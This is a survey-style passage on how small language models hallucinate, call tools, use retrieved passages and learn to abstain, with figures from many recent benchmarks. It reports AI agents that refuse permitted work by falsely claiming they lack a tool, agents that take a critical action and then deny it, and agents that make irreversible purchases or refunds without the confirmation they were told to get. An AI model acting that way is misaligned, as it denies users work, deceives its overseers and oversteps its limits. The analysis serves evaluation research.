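These results explain much of Llama 3.1 8B's low fabrication rate of 1.6%. Each response receives only one label, and fabrication means adding invented details after a call to a working tool. The model ignored the tool's result nearly twenty times as often as it fabricated details, and a user who receives a share price from the model's training data instead of the current one is still misinformed. The tool questions alone would not have shown that Llama 3.1 8B also called a tool on nearly every control question, where none was needed. It skipped the call on about a fifth of the questions that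 did need one. The 70-billion-parameter version also called tools on most of the control questions, while the Qwen models in the table never did, so unnecessary tool calls depend more on model family than on size.

### When failure looks like caution

A benchmark that rewards an agent for not acting has to distinguish a decision not to act from an inability to act. AA-Omniscience can identify an abstention from the model's answer, but a test of tool calls may check only that the model made no call. BFCL, the standard test of tool use, measures irrelevance detection this way. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs*, a 2026 comparison of open models, warns that a model that does not respond at all may score well on irrelevance detection by accident.

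Verma tested four models on requests that no offered tool could serve. Qwen3-8B correctly made no call 91.5% of the time, Llama 3.1 8B 79.0% and Mistral 7B 46.0%. A fourth model, which reasons before it acts, scored 97.5% and appeared to be the most cautious, but it wrote its calls in a format that the parser, the code that reads them, did not understand. On requests that did need a tool, only 20.5% of its outputs were valid. Verma excluded the model from the comparison.

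If a model makes a call on a share c of the irrelevant requests, and the parser can read a share v of those calls, then

recorded abstention = 1 − c · v

A model that called a tool every time would score 79.5% if the parser could read only 20.5% of its calls, which is slightly better than Llama 3.1 8B's actual score.

Small models are especially likely to benefit when an irrelevance test counts an unreadable call as a correct decision to make no call, because they often break the required format. In *Beyond Fluent Generation*, Qwen2.5-1.5B failed all 20 weather requests when it always chose the most likely token, but succeeded on 70% with random sampling. The saved outputs showed that the failures came from unreadable formatting rather than a general inability to copy the values. Such an irrelevance test would have counted the same unreadable calls as correct.

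A limit on output length can have a similar effect. In Verma's test, with reasoning switched on and a limit of 256 tokens, Qwen3-8B used all 256 on reasoning and never reached an answer. A harness that checks only for a tool call would record the missing call as caution.

Harnesses can also count tool calls that never happened. In *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open*, Santillana (2026) tested two small Spanish-language models for computer security. The 1.1-billion-parameter model scored 0.650 for tool use and the 660-million-parameter model scored 0.660, because the harness accepted the name of the right tool anywhere in the text. When Santillana required a well-formed call, the smaller model passed on all six examples, while the larger model passed on none because it had only written about tools.

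Counting every missing answer as wrong prevents false credit, but it doesn't separate honest refusals from failures. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese medical licensing exams, scores refusals, unreadable answers and software errors all as incorrect. That suits an exam, which aims to measure correct answers. But an agent scored this way would get the same mark for honestly saying "I can't find the stock figure" as for crashing.

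Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, solve this by testing in pairs. Each of their 263 pairs has one task that the agent should complete and a nearly identical one in which a single change means it should stop, such as a missing detail or a failed tool. The agent passes only if it gets both right. An agent that always acts scores zero, as does one that always refuses or crashes. An agent that acts at random with probability p passes a pair with probability

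p · (1 − p)

which is never more than 25%.

The benchmark checks both what the agent did and what it wrote. For tasks that change something, a program searches the log for the critical action, and a model judge reads the final message. On tasks where agents should have stopped, they did so and explained why in 59.9% of runs. In 17.8%, they took no critical action but didn't tell the user they had stopped, which the benchmark counts as a failure. In 19.7%, they took the critical action, and in the remaining 2.6%, they took it and then claimed they hadn't. An agent might, for example, cancel a flight and only then notice that the rebooking instructions conflict.

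The best of the 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs, and the average was 45.7%. The models completed 80.6% of the tasks they should have done but stopped on only 59.1% of those they should not have done. None of the 17 was a small model, so the results don't show how small agents would score. The paired design would suit small agents well, because an agent that broke the required format would fail the task it should complete, and therefore the pair.

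### What a sound measurement reports

Suppose a developer runs the warehouse agent on 200 stock questions. It gives 120 correct answers, fabricates 20, explicitly abstains on 30 and stops without explanation on 10. The harness cannot read the other 20 outputs. The fabrication rate is 10% of all runs, 11% of readable runs or 14% of answers given. Readers can calculate all three rates if the report gives the five counts, which they cannot recover from a single rate.

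Reports should also include excluded runs. Soni left three of 22 models out of the main ranking because of missing tool calls or unreadable output, and documented them separately. All three had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, and they made up half of the tested models known to be small. Among small models, the ranking therefore covers only those whose calls the harness could read, and these may be the better ones.

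A good test also includes tasks the agent should carry out normally, such as questions it can answer with a working tool, and reports how often the agent wrongly declines them. If a model judge labels the answers, the report should give the judge's agreement with people separately for hallucinated and non-hallucinated answers, because a single accuracy figure does not show how many false alarms the judge raises.

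The number of questions limits how precise any measured rate can be. With 750 questions, the 95% confidence interval for Llama 3.1 8B's rate of proper tool use ran from 43.8% to 50.9%. With 100 questions, the interval would be about 20 points wide, wider than the gap between many models.

Results for small models also depend on the software that runs them. Verma cites a study in which changing only the software moved one distilled model's mathematics score by up to 16.6 points. Readers therefore need to know the exact model and its compression, the parser, the output limit and the software version.

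Finally, the developer should keep the complete log of every run. Gurram could rescore Gemini-2.0-Flash because its tool calls and outputs were still available, but could not do the same for the small open models, whose step-by-step logs were gone.

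## Whether retrieval helps small models

A small model can store only a limited number of facts, so developers often let it look up others. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection of documents and adds the passages it finds to the model's prompt. The benefit depends on whether the model uses those passages, and studies of small models disagree sharply about whether they do.

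### From query to answer

Suppose a user asks the warehouse agent how long customers have to return a kettle. The developer has already cut the company's documents into short passages. The harness sends the user's question, or a query that the model writes, to a search program. A keyword search such as BM25 ranks passages by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. A dense search uses a second neural network to turn the query and every passage into lists of numbers, then picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the query's. The harness copies the top few passages into the prompt, and the model then writes its answer.

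The search may miss the passage that gives the return period, or it may find the passage and the model may fail to use it. If the search finds the right passage for a share h of questions, and the model uses it correctly in a share u of those cases, retrieval supplies the answer to a share

h · u

of all questions. With h = 0.6 and u = 0.5, that is 30%. A perfect search would raise it only to 50%, because the model would still waste half of the passages. To measure u separately, researchers skip the search and give the model a passage that contains the answer.

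### Accuracy with and without passages

Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, tested whether instruction-tuned models of 360 million to 8 billion parameters could use retrieved passages to answer 1,000 questions. Half of the questions came from Natural Questions, which asks for single facts, and half from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from different articles. The passages came from a sample of about 2% of English Wikipedia.

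Four of the models first answered without passages. For each model, Pandey called a question known if this first answer was right and unknown if it was wrong. The models then answered with passages from a dense search, and again with a passage that contained the answer placed at the top of the list. The sample contained such a passage for 756 questions, and the main results cover only those questions.

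| Model | Right without passages | Unknown questions gained: search / answer passage | Known questions lost: search / answer passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 360M | 1.3% | 0% / 0% | 100% / 100% (11 questions) |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 9.0% | 4.6% / 10.0% | 64.0% / 57.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 13.6% | 6.2% / 12.8% | 53.6% / 45.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18.5% | 8.0% / 14.6% | 51.2% / 41.6% |

Even with the answer in front of it, the 7B model got only 14.6% of its unknown questions right, and it lost 42% of the answers it had previously got right. The net effect of ordinary search weights the gain and the loss by the shares of unknown and known questions:

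0.815 × 8.0 − 0.185 × 51.2 ≈ −3 percentage points

Retrieval therefore lowered the model's accuracy from 18.5% to about 15.6%. By the same calculation, supplying the answer passage raised accuracy by 4.2 points.

When the 7B model failed even though it had the passage containing the answer, 61% of its responses had no meaningful overlap with the passage. Another 24% were refusals, which are failures but not hallucinations. Telling the 3B model to use the passages only if they helped made little difference. It scored 12.5% on a smaller set of questions, compared with 12.0% under the standard prompt and 19.5% without passages. Pandey concludes that the main obstacle for small models is using passages rather than finding them.

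### Problems with the test

Pandey scored answers by exact match, which requires the whole answer to equal the reference after minor clean-up. "The capital of Australia is Canberra, which was selected as the capital in 1908" counts as wrong because the reference is just "Canberra". Accepting such answers would raise the 7B model's score from 14.6% to about 21%, which is still low, so strict scoring explains only part of the result.

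The four models in the table were compressed to 4 bits per parameter, which could have weakened them. Llama 3.1 8B ran at 16 bits and also did worse with search, falling from 24.0% to 17.5% on 200 questions. Compression is therefore unlikely to be the whole cause, but Pandey did not give this model the answer passages.

A bigger problem is that Pandey chose the answer passages by searching for the answer's text, so a passage could contain "Andrew Lloyd Webber" without mentioning *The Phantom of the Opera*. A 2% sample of Wikipedia should contain few of the articles that the questions were based on, yet it had a matching passage for 76% of the questions. Many of the matches were probably incidental. If so, some of the refusals were correct, and some of the "irrelevant" answers came from models that had nothing relevant to read. Removing the lowest-scoring 15% of the passages changed the results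 by at most one point, but removing so few would not fix the problem if most of the passages had it.

The small sample also made the ordinary search less effective. The paper reports that the top five results contained the answer's text for 16.3% of the 1,000 questions, but that average includes a third set of questions on which the search found nothing. The correct figure, which excludes that set, is 24.5%, so the search still usually failed to return the answer.

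Finally, splitting questions into known and unknown fixes the starting scores at 100% and 0%, so scores can only fall on known questions and only rise on unknown ones. If a model sometimes guesses correctly, rewording the prompt alone would turn some known answers into errors, and Pandey did not measure how many. The 42% loss may therefore overstate the harm done by the passages. The net figure of −3 points avoids this problem because it is the difference between two overall scores.

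### Better passages, better answers

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested the same Qwen2.5 models and found the opposite, that retrieval helped. The models received the top three passages from a dense search of a full 2018 copy of Wikipedia, with no extra training. On Natural Questions, the 7B model rose from 13.4% to 34.9% and the 3B model from 10.6% to 34.8%. On HotpotQA, the 7B model rose from 18.3% to 29.9% and the 3B model from 14.9% to 25.5%. These scores also use exact match, so strict scoring alone cannot explain why retrieval hurt in Pandey's test.

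A single search helped less when the question required several linked facts. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, which tests such questions, the 7B model's score fell from 25.0% to 23.5%. *AdaSearch* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found a larger drop for Llama 3.2 3B, from 16.2% to 8.3%, although its average over seven tests rose from 16.9% to 23.4%.

*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) provides the most direct check on Pandey's result. It tested Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, all compressed to about 4 bits, on questions from the same two datasets, and supplied the passages that the datasets list as supporting each answer. The models attempted 92% of the questions, and 56.9% of those attempts were exact matches. Setiawan's software also forced each response into a fixed format with a separate answer field, which discouraged the long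 sentences that exact match penalises. The comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from the format and how much from the passages, but it rules out the explanation that compressed 7B models are generally unable to use the passages they are given.

The same models also relied on false passages. Setiawan took a supporting passage, replaced the answer with a wrong one of the same kind, and placed it among four passages that lacked the answer. Setiawan prompted the models to abstain if the context was insufficient. They answered at most 1% of the questions when no passage contained an answer, but 41.6% when one contained the false answer. In 63% of those responses, they repeated the planted error. Comparing each answer with the model's answer from memory reduced the 41.6% to 13.3%, but it also reduced the share of questions the models answered when the passages were correct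 from 79.3% to 33.4%.

Retrieval can also leave answer quality unchanged. *MAM-AI* (2026) describes an on-device medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. Adding passages from medical guidelines changed a quality score by −0.01 for a 4-billion-parameter model and by −0.10 for a 33-billion-parameter model. The developers kept retrieval because a clinician can check each claim against the cited guideline.

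### Training on retrieved passages

Ordinary instruction tuning may give a model little practice in picking one useful passage out of several. *RAFT* (Zhang, Patil and colleagues, 2024), an early attempt to teach this skill, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on questions with one supporting document and four distractors. The example answers included step-by-step reasoning and quotes from the supporting document.

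With documents in the prompt, the chat model without further training scored 0.03% on HotpotQA and the RAFT model scored 35.28%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the near-zero score to the chat model's style of answering, so it is weak evidence about whether the model could read the documents. The same model fine-tuned on questions and answers without documents is a fairer comparison. Given documents at test time, it scored 4.41% on HotpotQA. On PubMed, a set of yes-or-no medical questions, it scored 71.6%, close to RAFT's 73.3%.

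RAFT also omits the supporting document from some training examples but keeps the answer, to make the model memorise material from its field. The share of examples that worked best with the document included ranged from 40% to 100%, depending on the dataset. Omitting the document could be risky for an agent, because it trains the model to answer even when its passages do not support the answer. Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy but not how often the model invented answers when the search failed.

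### Small models that search for themselves

More recent methods train the model to run the search as well as read the results. In *Search-R1*, the model calls a search engine, gets three passages back each time, and can search again before giving its final answer. Reinforcement learning rewards it only if that answer exactly matches the reference. The model is trained only on the text it wrote, not on the retrieved passages. When the passages were included in training, a 7B model's average score was 34.3% instead of 43.1%.

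The table shows average scores over seven tests for the instruction-tuned models.

| Method | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval, no extra training | 13.4% | 18.1% |
| One search, no extra training | 27.0% | 30.4% |
| Reinforcement learning without search | 22.4% | 27.1% |
| Reinforcement learning with search | 32.5% | 38.5% |

At both sizes, a single search accounts for more than half of the total gain, and training the model to search accounts for the rest. The paper's headline improvement of 41% for the 7B model comes from training the pretrained version, which reached 43.1%. For the instruction-tuned version, the improvement over a single search is 27%. *ReSearch* (2025), which uses a similar method, reports 43.5% on HotpotQA for Qwen2.5 7B, and its models also learned to search more often during training.

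Without such training, very small models search too little. *Think Big, Search Small* (2026) used Qwen3-1.7B to look up facts for a larger model that planned the work. The small model ran a second search in only 11 of 6,348 cases. After fine-tuning on examples with repeated searches, it did the job slightly better than the large model DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Search, Do not Guess*, trace part of the problem to the examples that small models learn from. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on successful runs by Qwen3-32B, which sometimes skipped a search because its parameters already held the fact. The small model learned to skip searches for facts that its own parameters did not hold. Liu and colleagues then kept only the runs in which the larger model looked up everything, and removed those with phrases such as "I remember". Scores in the table measure word overlap with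 the correct answer, from 0 to 100.

| Model | HotpotQA | Bamboogle | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B, untrained | 42.3 | 50.6 | 1.72 |
| Trained on ordinary runs | 47.9 | 53.2 | 1.89 |
| Trained on runs that always search | 57.6 | 70.6 | 2.47 |
| Qwen3 8B, untrained | 58.2 | 71.5 | not given |
| Qwen3 32B, the teacher | 60.3 | 73.1 | 3.02 |

The 1.7B model nearly matched one almost five times its size. It was also less affected by failed searches. When the researchers made 10% of searches fail, the always-search model lost about two points, while the untrained model and the one trained on ordinary runs lost about 12. On BrowseComp-Plus, a harder test, always searching brought no gain over ordinary training (10.0 compared with 10.1), and the teacher scored 21.0.

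Liu and colleagues also gave Qwen3-1.7B the evidence that the teacher had found for 926 questions, and it answered 74.7% of them correctly. They compare this with 47.9%, but that appears to be the HotpotQA score in the table, from a different set of questions. The 926 questions were also easier than average, because they chose only questions that the teacher had answered correctly. The size of the gain is therefore uncertain, but the result again shows a small model using good passages well.

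### Searching only when unsure

Searching every time takes time, can send private queries off the machine, and exposes the model to misleading text. A harness could instead search only when the model is unlikely to know the answer. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* lists possible triggers, including an obscure subject, a low-probability word in a drafted sentence, and signals in the model's internal activations.

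Training can also teach the model to make this choice. A method called IKEA uses the following reward, as *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) gives it, where n is the number of searches and n_max the limit:

- a · (1 − n/n_max) for a right answer
- 0 for a wrong answer without a search
- b for a wrong answer after at least one search

The first line favours answering from memory when the model can, and the last favours searching when the model would otherwise guess wrongly.

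Lin and colleagues' method, AdaSearch, trains a model to decide when to search, and does not rely on counting searches. The model first learns to answer both from memory and with a search tool. It then answers each training question several times from memory. If it is right at least half the time, the correct decision for that question is not to search. A second round of training rewards the model for predicting the correct decision before it answers.

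With Qwen2.5 3B, AdaSearch averaged 36.0% over seven tests, compared with 38.1% for a model that always searched and 35.3% for IKEA. With Llama 3.2 3B, it averaged 39.0%, compared with 40.7% for always searching. It made roughly a third fewer searches. But when the models answered from memory instead of searching, Qwen was right only about 45% of the time and Llama only 53%, which is a poor record for a user worried about hallucination.

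When Liu and colleagues let their 1.7-billion-parameter always-search model answer its most confident 5% of queries from memory, its HotpotQA score fell by 4.8 points. The model averaged 2.47 searches per question, so the change could affect at most about one question in eight. For Qwen3 32B, the drop was 0.3 points. They conclude that very small models should always search. AdaSearch may have found a smaller loss because its models were larger, were trained in when to search, or faced easier questions. Harder questions can require a chain of queries, and an error in one can ruin the whole chain.

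Qi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *MetaRAG*, trained Qwen2.5 models to decide after each search whether to search again or answer. During training, they asked the model whether it could answer confidently and compared its probabilities for "Yes" and "No". A correct final answer earned up to 10% more reward if the model had searched when "No" was more likely and answered when "Yes" was. The 3B model averaged 41.7% with 1.60 searches per question, compared with 33.6% and 2.45 searches for *Search-R1*. The 7B model averaged 45.4% with 1.74 searches, compared with 39.6% and 2.61.

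The extra reward mainly reduced the number of searches. Without it, the 3B model scored 41.9% and searched 2.14 times per question. Scores from different papers should also be compared with care, because Lin and colleagues trained their own 3B *Search-R1* model and obtained 38.1%, 4.5 points more than the score that Qi and colleagues used.

### What an agent can look up

Retrieval can correct a false belief about something written in a document. The warehouse agent can use it to find out that W07 means Leeds, how long customers have to return a kettle, or which arguments a tool requires. Retrieval is less suitable for facts that change during the day. If the search returns last week's stock report, a small model may repeat the old count as readily as Setiawan's models repeated a planted name. For current stock counts, the agent should query the stock database instead.

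Only the harness's log or the order database can show whether an agent placed an order ten minutes ago, because a document collection doesn't record that. If a handbook in the collection says that the system confirms every order by email, a model that reads it may be more inclined to write "you will receive a confirmation", whether or not it placed the order.

A harness can make its log searchable, which may help small models because they handle long contexts poorly. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) compared giving models a long text with giving them only three passages from it. On a synthetic test, the passages raised Qwen3 14B's score from 75.8% to 89.6% and Gemma 3 12B's from 52.1% to 71.3%, though part of Gemma's gain came from producing fewer unreadable answers. *Bud ContextCompact 2.0* (2026) tested small models on questions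 about recorded agent sessions and found that the models were more accurate with a condensed history that placed the relevant evidence next to the question. But the layout mattered. In an earlier version, a 1.2-billion-parameter model scored 25.1%, compared with 25.5% when the harness simply cut the history short.

These tests measure whether a model can recall what the record contains, not whether the record is true. A search could return the agent's own false message "order placed" as evidence, so a safer design would search only the tool calls the harness ran and the outputs it received.

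## Training small models to decline, ask or admit ignorance

When a search finds nothing useful or no tool fits the request, a small model should decline, ask the user for a missing detail such as a warehouse code, or say that it doesn't know, rather than make up an answer.

A prompt can give a model the option to decline, ask or admit ignorance, as the required status line does for failed tools. Training is meant to make these responses habitual, but a model can easily learn to overuse them.

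### Labelling what a model does not know

Early methods built their training examples from the model's own mistakes. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) had a model answer each training question once. Each training example then gave the question and its correct answer, followed by "I am sure" if the model had answered correctly or "I am unsure" if it had not. They fine-tuned the model on these examples with the ordinary loss, applied to both the answer and the statement of certainty.

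The R-Tuning paper tested OpenLLaMA 3B, LLaMA 7B and LLaMA 13B, and scored how well each model's confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones, from 0 to 100. On MMLU, the 13B model scored 68.9 with R-Tuning, up from 51.9 with ordinary fine-tuning. On factual questions from subject areas outside the training data, R-Tuning lowered the 7B model's score from 78.1 to 74.6. On three sets of unanswerable questions, the R-Tuning models refused 87% to 99% of the questions, while ordinary fine-tuned models refused at most 35%. A model that was unsure about everything would have scored 100% on those sets, so the results reveal little about needless refusals.

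A single attempt also doesn't reliably show what a model knows, since a lucky guess counts as knowledge. Zhang and colleagues asked each question ten times and labelled the half of the questions whose answers varied most as unsure. This version scored higher than the single-attempt version in eight of twelve comparisons. Both versions still train the model on correct answers that it doesn't know, which Gekhman and colleagues later linked to forgetting.

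Replacing those answers with "I don't know" avoids that problem but can make a model far too cautious. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, trained Qwen2.5 7B this way, treating a question as unknown if 256 attempts produced no right answer. Across four question sets, wrong answers fell from 61.4% to 11.3%, but right answers also fell, from 22.7% to 9.8%. On school mathematics problems, the trained model, apparently Llama 3.1 8B, abstained on 91.3% and solved 2.4%, compared with 83.0% solved by the original model.

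### Adding "ask" and "decline" to the choices

An agent that lacks a required argument needs to ask the user for it, and training on "I don't know" examples does not teach this. *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) provides a test and a training set built around four choices: answer directly, call a tool, ask the user for missing information, or say that the available tools cannot handle the request. Every question needs a tool, so a direct answer is always a hallucination.

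Each example began as a request with a known correct call. For some, a language model rewrote the request to leave out one required argument, so the right response was to ask for it. For others, it wrote a related request that the tool could not fulfill. For example, a tool that retrieves student records might be paired with a question about grades. These related requests are harder than the irrelevance questions in BFCL, where the offered tools often have nothing to do with the request.

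The researchers compared supervised fine-tuning with preference training on Mistral-NeMo-Minitron models. In a preference pair, the wrong response might be a call with an invented argument where the model should have asked. They used a variant of DPO, whose loss for one pair is

−log σ( β · [ log p(y⁺)/p_ref(y⁺) − log p(y⁻)/p_ref(y⁻) ] )

y⁺ is the preferred response, y⁻ the rejected one, p the probability under the model in training and p_ref the probability under a frozen copy. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one, and β controls how strongly that gain affects the loss. To keep the models from calling tools too rarely, half of the pairs contrasted a correct call with a faulty one.

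| Model and training | When2Call accuracy | Called a tool when none was offered | BFCL call accuracy | BFCL irrelevance detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, ordinary tool data | 47.8% | 16% | 57.9% | 41.1% |
| 4B, fine-tuned on When2Call | 67.8% | 4.3% | 51.7% | 67.5% |
| 4B, preference training | 69.1% | 1.9% | 54.0% | 77.4% |
| 8B, ordinary tool data | 49.1% | 19% | 62.2% | 36.3% |
| 8B, fine-tuned on When2Call | 68.2% | 7.0% | 57.5% | 61.0% |
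| 8B, preference training | 70.0% | 1.2% | 62.5% | 78.1% |

Both models made fewer correct calls after fine-tuning. Preference training lowered the 4B model's score by 3.9 points but did not lower the 8B model's. Ross and colleagues also had a second model judge free-form answers to 300 of the questions. The preference-trained 8B model got an F1 score of 66.1 and the 4B model 64.3, compared with 64.6 for GPT-4 Turbo and 61.3 for GPT-4o. Ross and colleagues state that the GPT-4 models did better than the trained small ones, but they are comparing judged answers with multiple-choice scores. The small models had an advantage under either scoring method, because the same procedure produced their training data and the test.

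Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing Tool Hallucination via Reliability Alignment*, gave the agent two extra actions that it could write like tool calls. *TalkToUser* asks for missing information, and *ChangeTools* reports that the offered tools do not fit. Their method, Relign, ranks the options at each step:

correct call > TalkToUser or ChangeTools > hallucinated call

Relign first fine-tunes the model on 10,000 tasks, of which 3,000 have the wrong tools and 3,000 lack an argument. The model then attempts the tasks, GPT-4o sorts its actions into the three ranks, and DPO trains the model on pairs of actions from different ranks.

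The test has 348 solvable tasks and 610 that the agent cannot complete as given. The average share of hallucinated calls fell from 50.8% to 14.6% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 49.2% to 17.6% for Qwen2.5 7B. The share of tasks passed without a hallucinated result rose from 65.3% to 77.2% for Llama and from 65.1% to 73.0% for Qwen. Using DPO without the first stage lowered Llama's share of hallucinated calls only to 46.1%, probably because a model that never writes *TalkToUser* produces no examples of it for DPO to reinforce.

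These rates cover more than what most researchers call hallucination, since Xu and colleagues also count malformed calls and exact repeats. GPT-4o both labelled the training pairs and scored the test, so the models may have learned some of GPT-4o's quirks. In a separate experiment, increasing ordinary tool data from 1,000 to 5,000 examples made Llama 3.1 more successful but did not reduce its hallucinated calls.

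### Rewarding an honest "I don't know"

Reinforcement learning can score the model's own attempts, so the line between known and unknown questions can move as the model changes. Wei and colleagues used this reward for a response:

- +1 if it is right
- 0 if it abstains
- −1 if it is wrong

This is the penalty scoring rule with a threshold of 0.5, applied during training instead of in a test.

The training method, group relative policy optimisation, samples several responses to each question and compares them. Each response gets an advantage:

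advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

Training makes a response more likely if it has a positive advantage, meaning it scores above the average for that question. Suppose the model responds eight times to a question it can't answer, abstaining twice and giving six wrong answers. If the reward is −1 for everything except a right answer, all eight responses score the same and the model learns nothing from them. The three-way reward scores abstentions higher than wrong answers, so the two abstentions are above average and become more likely.

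The table gives the average percentages of right and wrong answers over four sets of questions. In the remaining cases, the model almost always abstained.

| Model | Untrained, right / wrong | Rewarded only for right answers, right / wrong | Three-way reward, right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, no passages | 22.7 / 61.4 | 28.6 / 70.6 | 18.6 / 12.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no passages | 32.1 / 53.1 | 36.7 / 63.3 | 31.0 / 20.5 |
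| Qwen2.5 7B, with passages | 38.6 / 46.5 | 47.9 / 50.1 | 37.6 / 14.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with passages | 37.7 / 54.1 | 52.2 / 47.7 | 44.4 / 18.8 |

Wrong answers fell by about three fifths or more in every row. The trained models gave only slightly fewer right answers than the untrained models, and Llama with passages gave more, but the untrained models had not practised answering these kinds of questions. When the same training rewarded only right answers, the models gave 6 to 10 points more right answers than when it also rewarded declining. Some of those extra right answers were lucky guesses, so not all of the difference is lost knowledge.

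The effect of training varied among smaller models. On CRAG, the question set used for training, Llama 3.2 3B's wrong answers fell from 45.1% to 21.5%, and its right answers rose from 47.0% to 48.9%. Qwen2.5 3B's wrong answers fell from 45.4% to 16.2%, but its right answers also fell, from 45.1% to 38.1%.

The method depends heavily on the program that marks the answers. When Wei and colleagues marked answers with a simple rule instead of a language model, the trained model abstained on 96.4% of questions and got none right. A strict rule probably marks many right answers as wrong, which teaches the model to abstain.

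Several papers from 2026 study this tendency to abstain too much. *KARL* (2026) found that the groups with the most influence on abstention contained only wrong answers and abstentions. In such a group, abstaining gets a positive advantage whenever its reward is higher than a wrong answer's, however small the difference. In the group of eight, its advantage is 1.73 whether a wrong answer loses 1 point or 10, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the penalty. A small model should produce more groups without a right answer, so training may push it harder to abstain.

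By Wei and colleagues' formula, a right answer in the group reverses that pressure only if right answers outnumber wrong ones, although they describe every group with a right answer as discouraging abstention. With one right answer, one abstention and six wrong answers, the average reward is −0.625, so the abstention still scores above average. Once the model abstains every time, all rewards are equal and nothing pushes it to answer again. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyses this kind of collapse and proposes a repair.

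Other successors adjust the credit for abstaining. *TIAR* (2026) varies it with the difficulty of the question. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trains search agents with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and a variable reward for abstaining:

r(question) = base(question) − correction

The reward for refusing to answer a question has a base and a correction. The base depends on how often an earlier version of the agent, trained without abstention, answered that question correctly. The correction lowers the reward when the agent refuses too often and raises it when the agent refuses too rarely.

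Training with a fixed penalty also fixes how cautious the model is. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that if errors become more serious, a developer would generally have to retrain the model or choose another. Its method trains the model on explicit confidence targets so that one model can follow different targets. Less demanding methods may be enough for some uses. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) compares training, prompting and a separate step that decides which answers to release.

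### Counting false answers and needless refusals

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes the reward for abstaining as a direct control over the trade-off between accuracy and hallucination. Wei and colleagues varied this reward for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG with passages, which makes it possible to count both kinds of error. If the reward is r, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the chance of being right is above (1 + r)/2. The counts below convert their percentages to numbers per 1,000 questions.

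| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 577 | 269 | 154 |
| 0 | 50% | 566 | 194 | 240 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 505 | 158 | 337 |

Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 avoids 75 wrong answers and loses 11 right ones, a worthwhile trade-off for almost any use. Raising it again to 0.5 avoids only 36 more wrong answers and loses 61 more right ones. The second increase is worth making only if a wrong answer does at least 1.7 times as much harm as a right answer does good. It could make sense for an agent that orders stock, but less so for one that suggests search terms.

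For tool calls, the benefit of training also depends on how many requests the agent should decline. Preference training on When2Call raised the 4B model's irrelevance detection by 36.3 points and lowered its call accuracy by 3.9 points. At these rates, if 50 of 1,000 requests have no suitable tool, the agent would make 18 fewer unsuitable calls and 37 fewer correct ones. If 200 have none, it would make 73 fewer unsuitable calls and 31 fewer correct ones. If the two errors matter equally, the training helps only when at least about one request in ten has no suitable tool.

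A benchmark with equal numbers of requests that the agent can and can't serve would show a large gain from training it to decline, even if its users nearly always ask for something it can do. Developers therefore need to know how often the agent declines requests it can serve, how often it attempts requests it can't, and roughly how often its users make requests it can't serve.

### Refusal phrases in the training data

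Training data can unintentionally teach a model to refuse too often. In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, Kovalenko and Redchych fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 20,977 examples of tool use. About 6,000 came from a simulated office assistant, and the rest from public collections. After training, the model completed 99.4% of new office tasks, up from 52.6%, but its accuracy at calling tools on BFCL fell from 88.0% to 31.4%.

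The model had mostly stopped calling tools. It made no call on 374 of 400 simple requests, and in 255 of those it replied that it had no access to the tool it had just been given. The researchers traced this to the public data, where about 780 of the sampled conversations contained refusal phrases such as "I don't have access to tools that...". The model used these phrases for any request that looked like a calculation. The office tasks did not reveal the problem because each one either needed a call or clearly had nothing to do with the tools.

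Removing 1,751 conversations with such phrases and limiting how many conversations began without a call restored call accuracy to 84.8%. But irrelevance detection fell to 75.0%, compared with 88.8% in the original model. The filter had also removed the examples that taught the model to decline properly, and every remaining public conversation contained a call. For example, when a user asked for an external rate of return, the model called a tool for the internal rate of return.

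Kovalenko and Redchych tried two ways of restoring a model's ability to decline requests. In the first, they removed the necessary tool from a tenth of the office tasks and trained the model to say which ability was missing. In the second, they replaced 1,500 public examples with near misses, in which the offered tools matched the topic of the request but could not fulfil it. They took the refusals from the original model and kept only the cases it had declined.

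They tested all versions on an online shop whose tools never appeared in training. The prompt told the agent to get the user's confirmation before any irreversible action, such as paying, cancelling an order or issuing a refund. A program replayed the agent's calls from 547 tasks and counted the irreversible ones made without confirmation.

| Training of Qwen3-4B | BFCL call accuracy | BFCL irrelevance detection | Shop tasks completed | Unconfirmed irreversible actions |
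|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.0% | 88.8% | 74.4% | 7 |
| Unfiltered data | 31.4% | 95.8% | 79.0% | 37 |
| Filtered data | 84.8% | 75.0% | 82.6% | 24 |
| Filtered, with missing tools | 87.0% | 75.0% | 77.9% | 42 |
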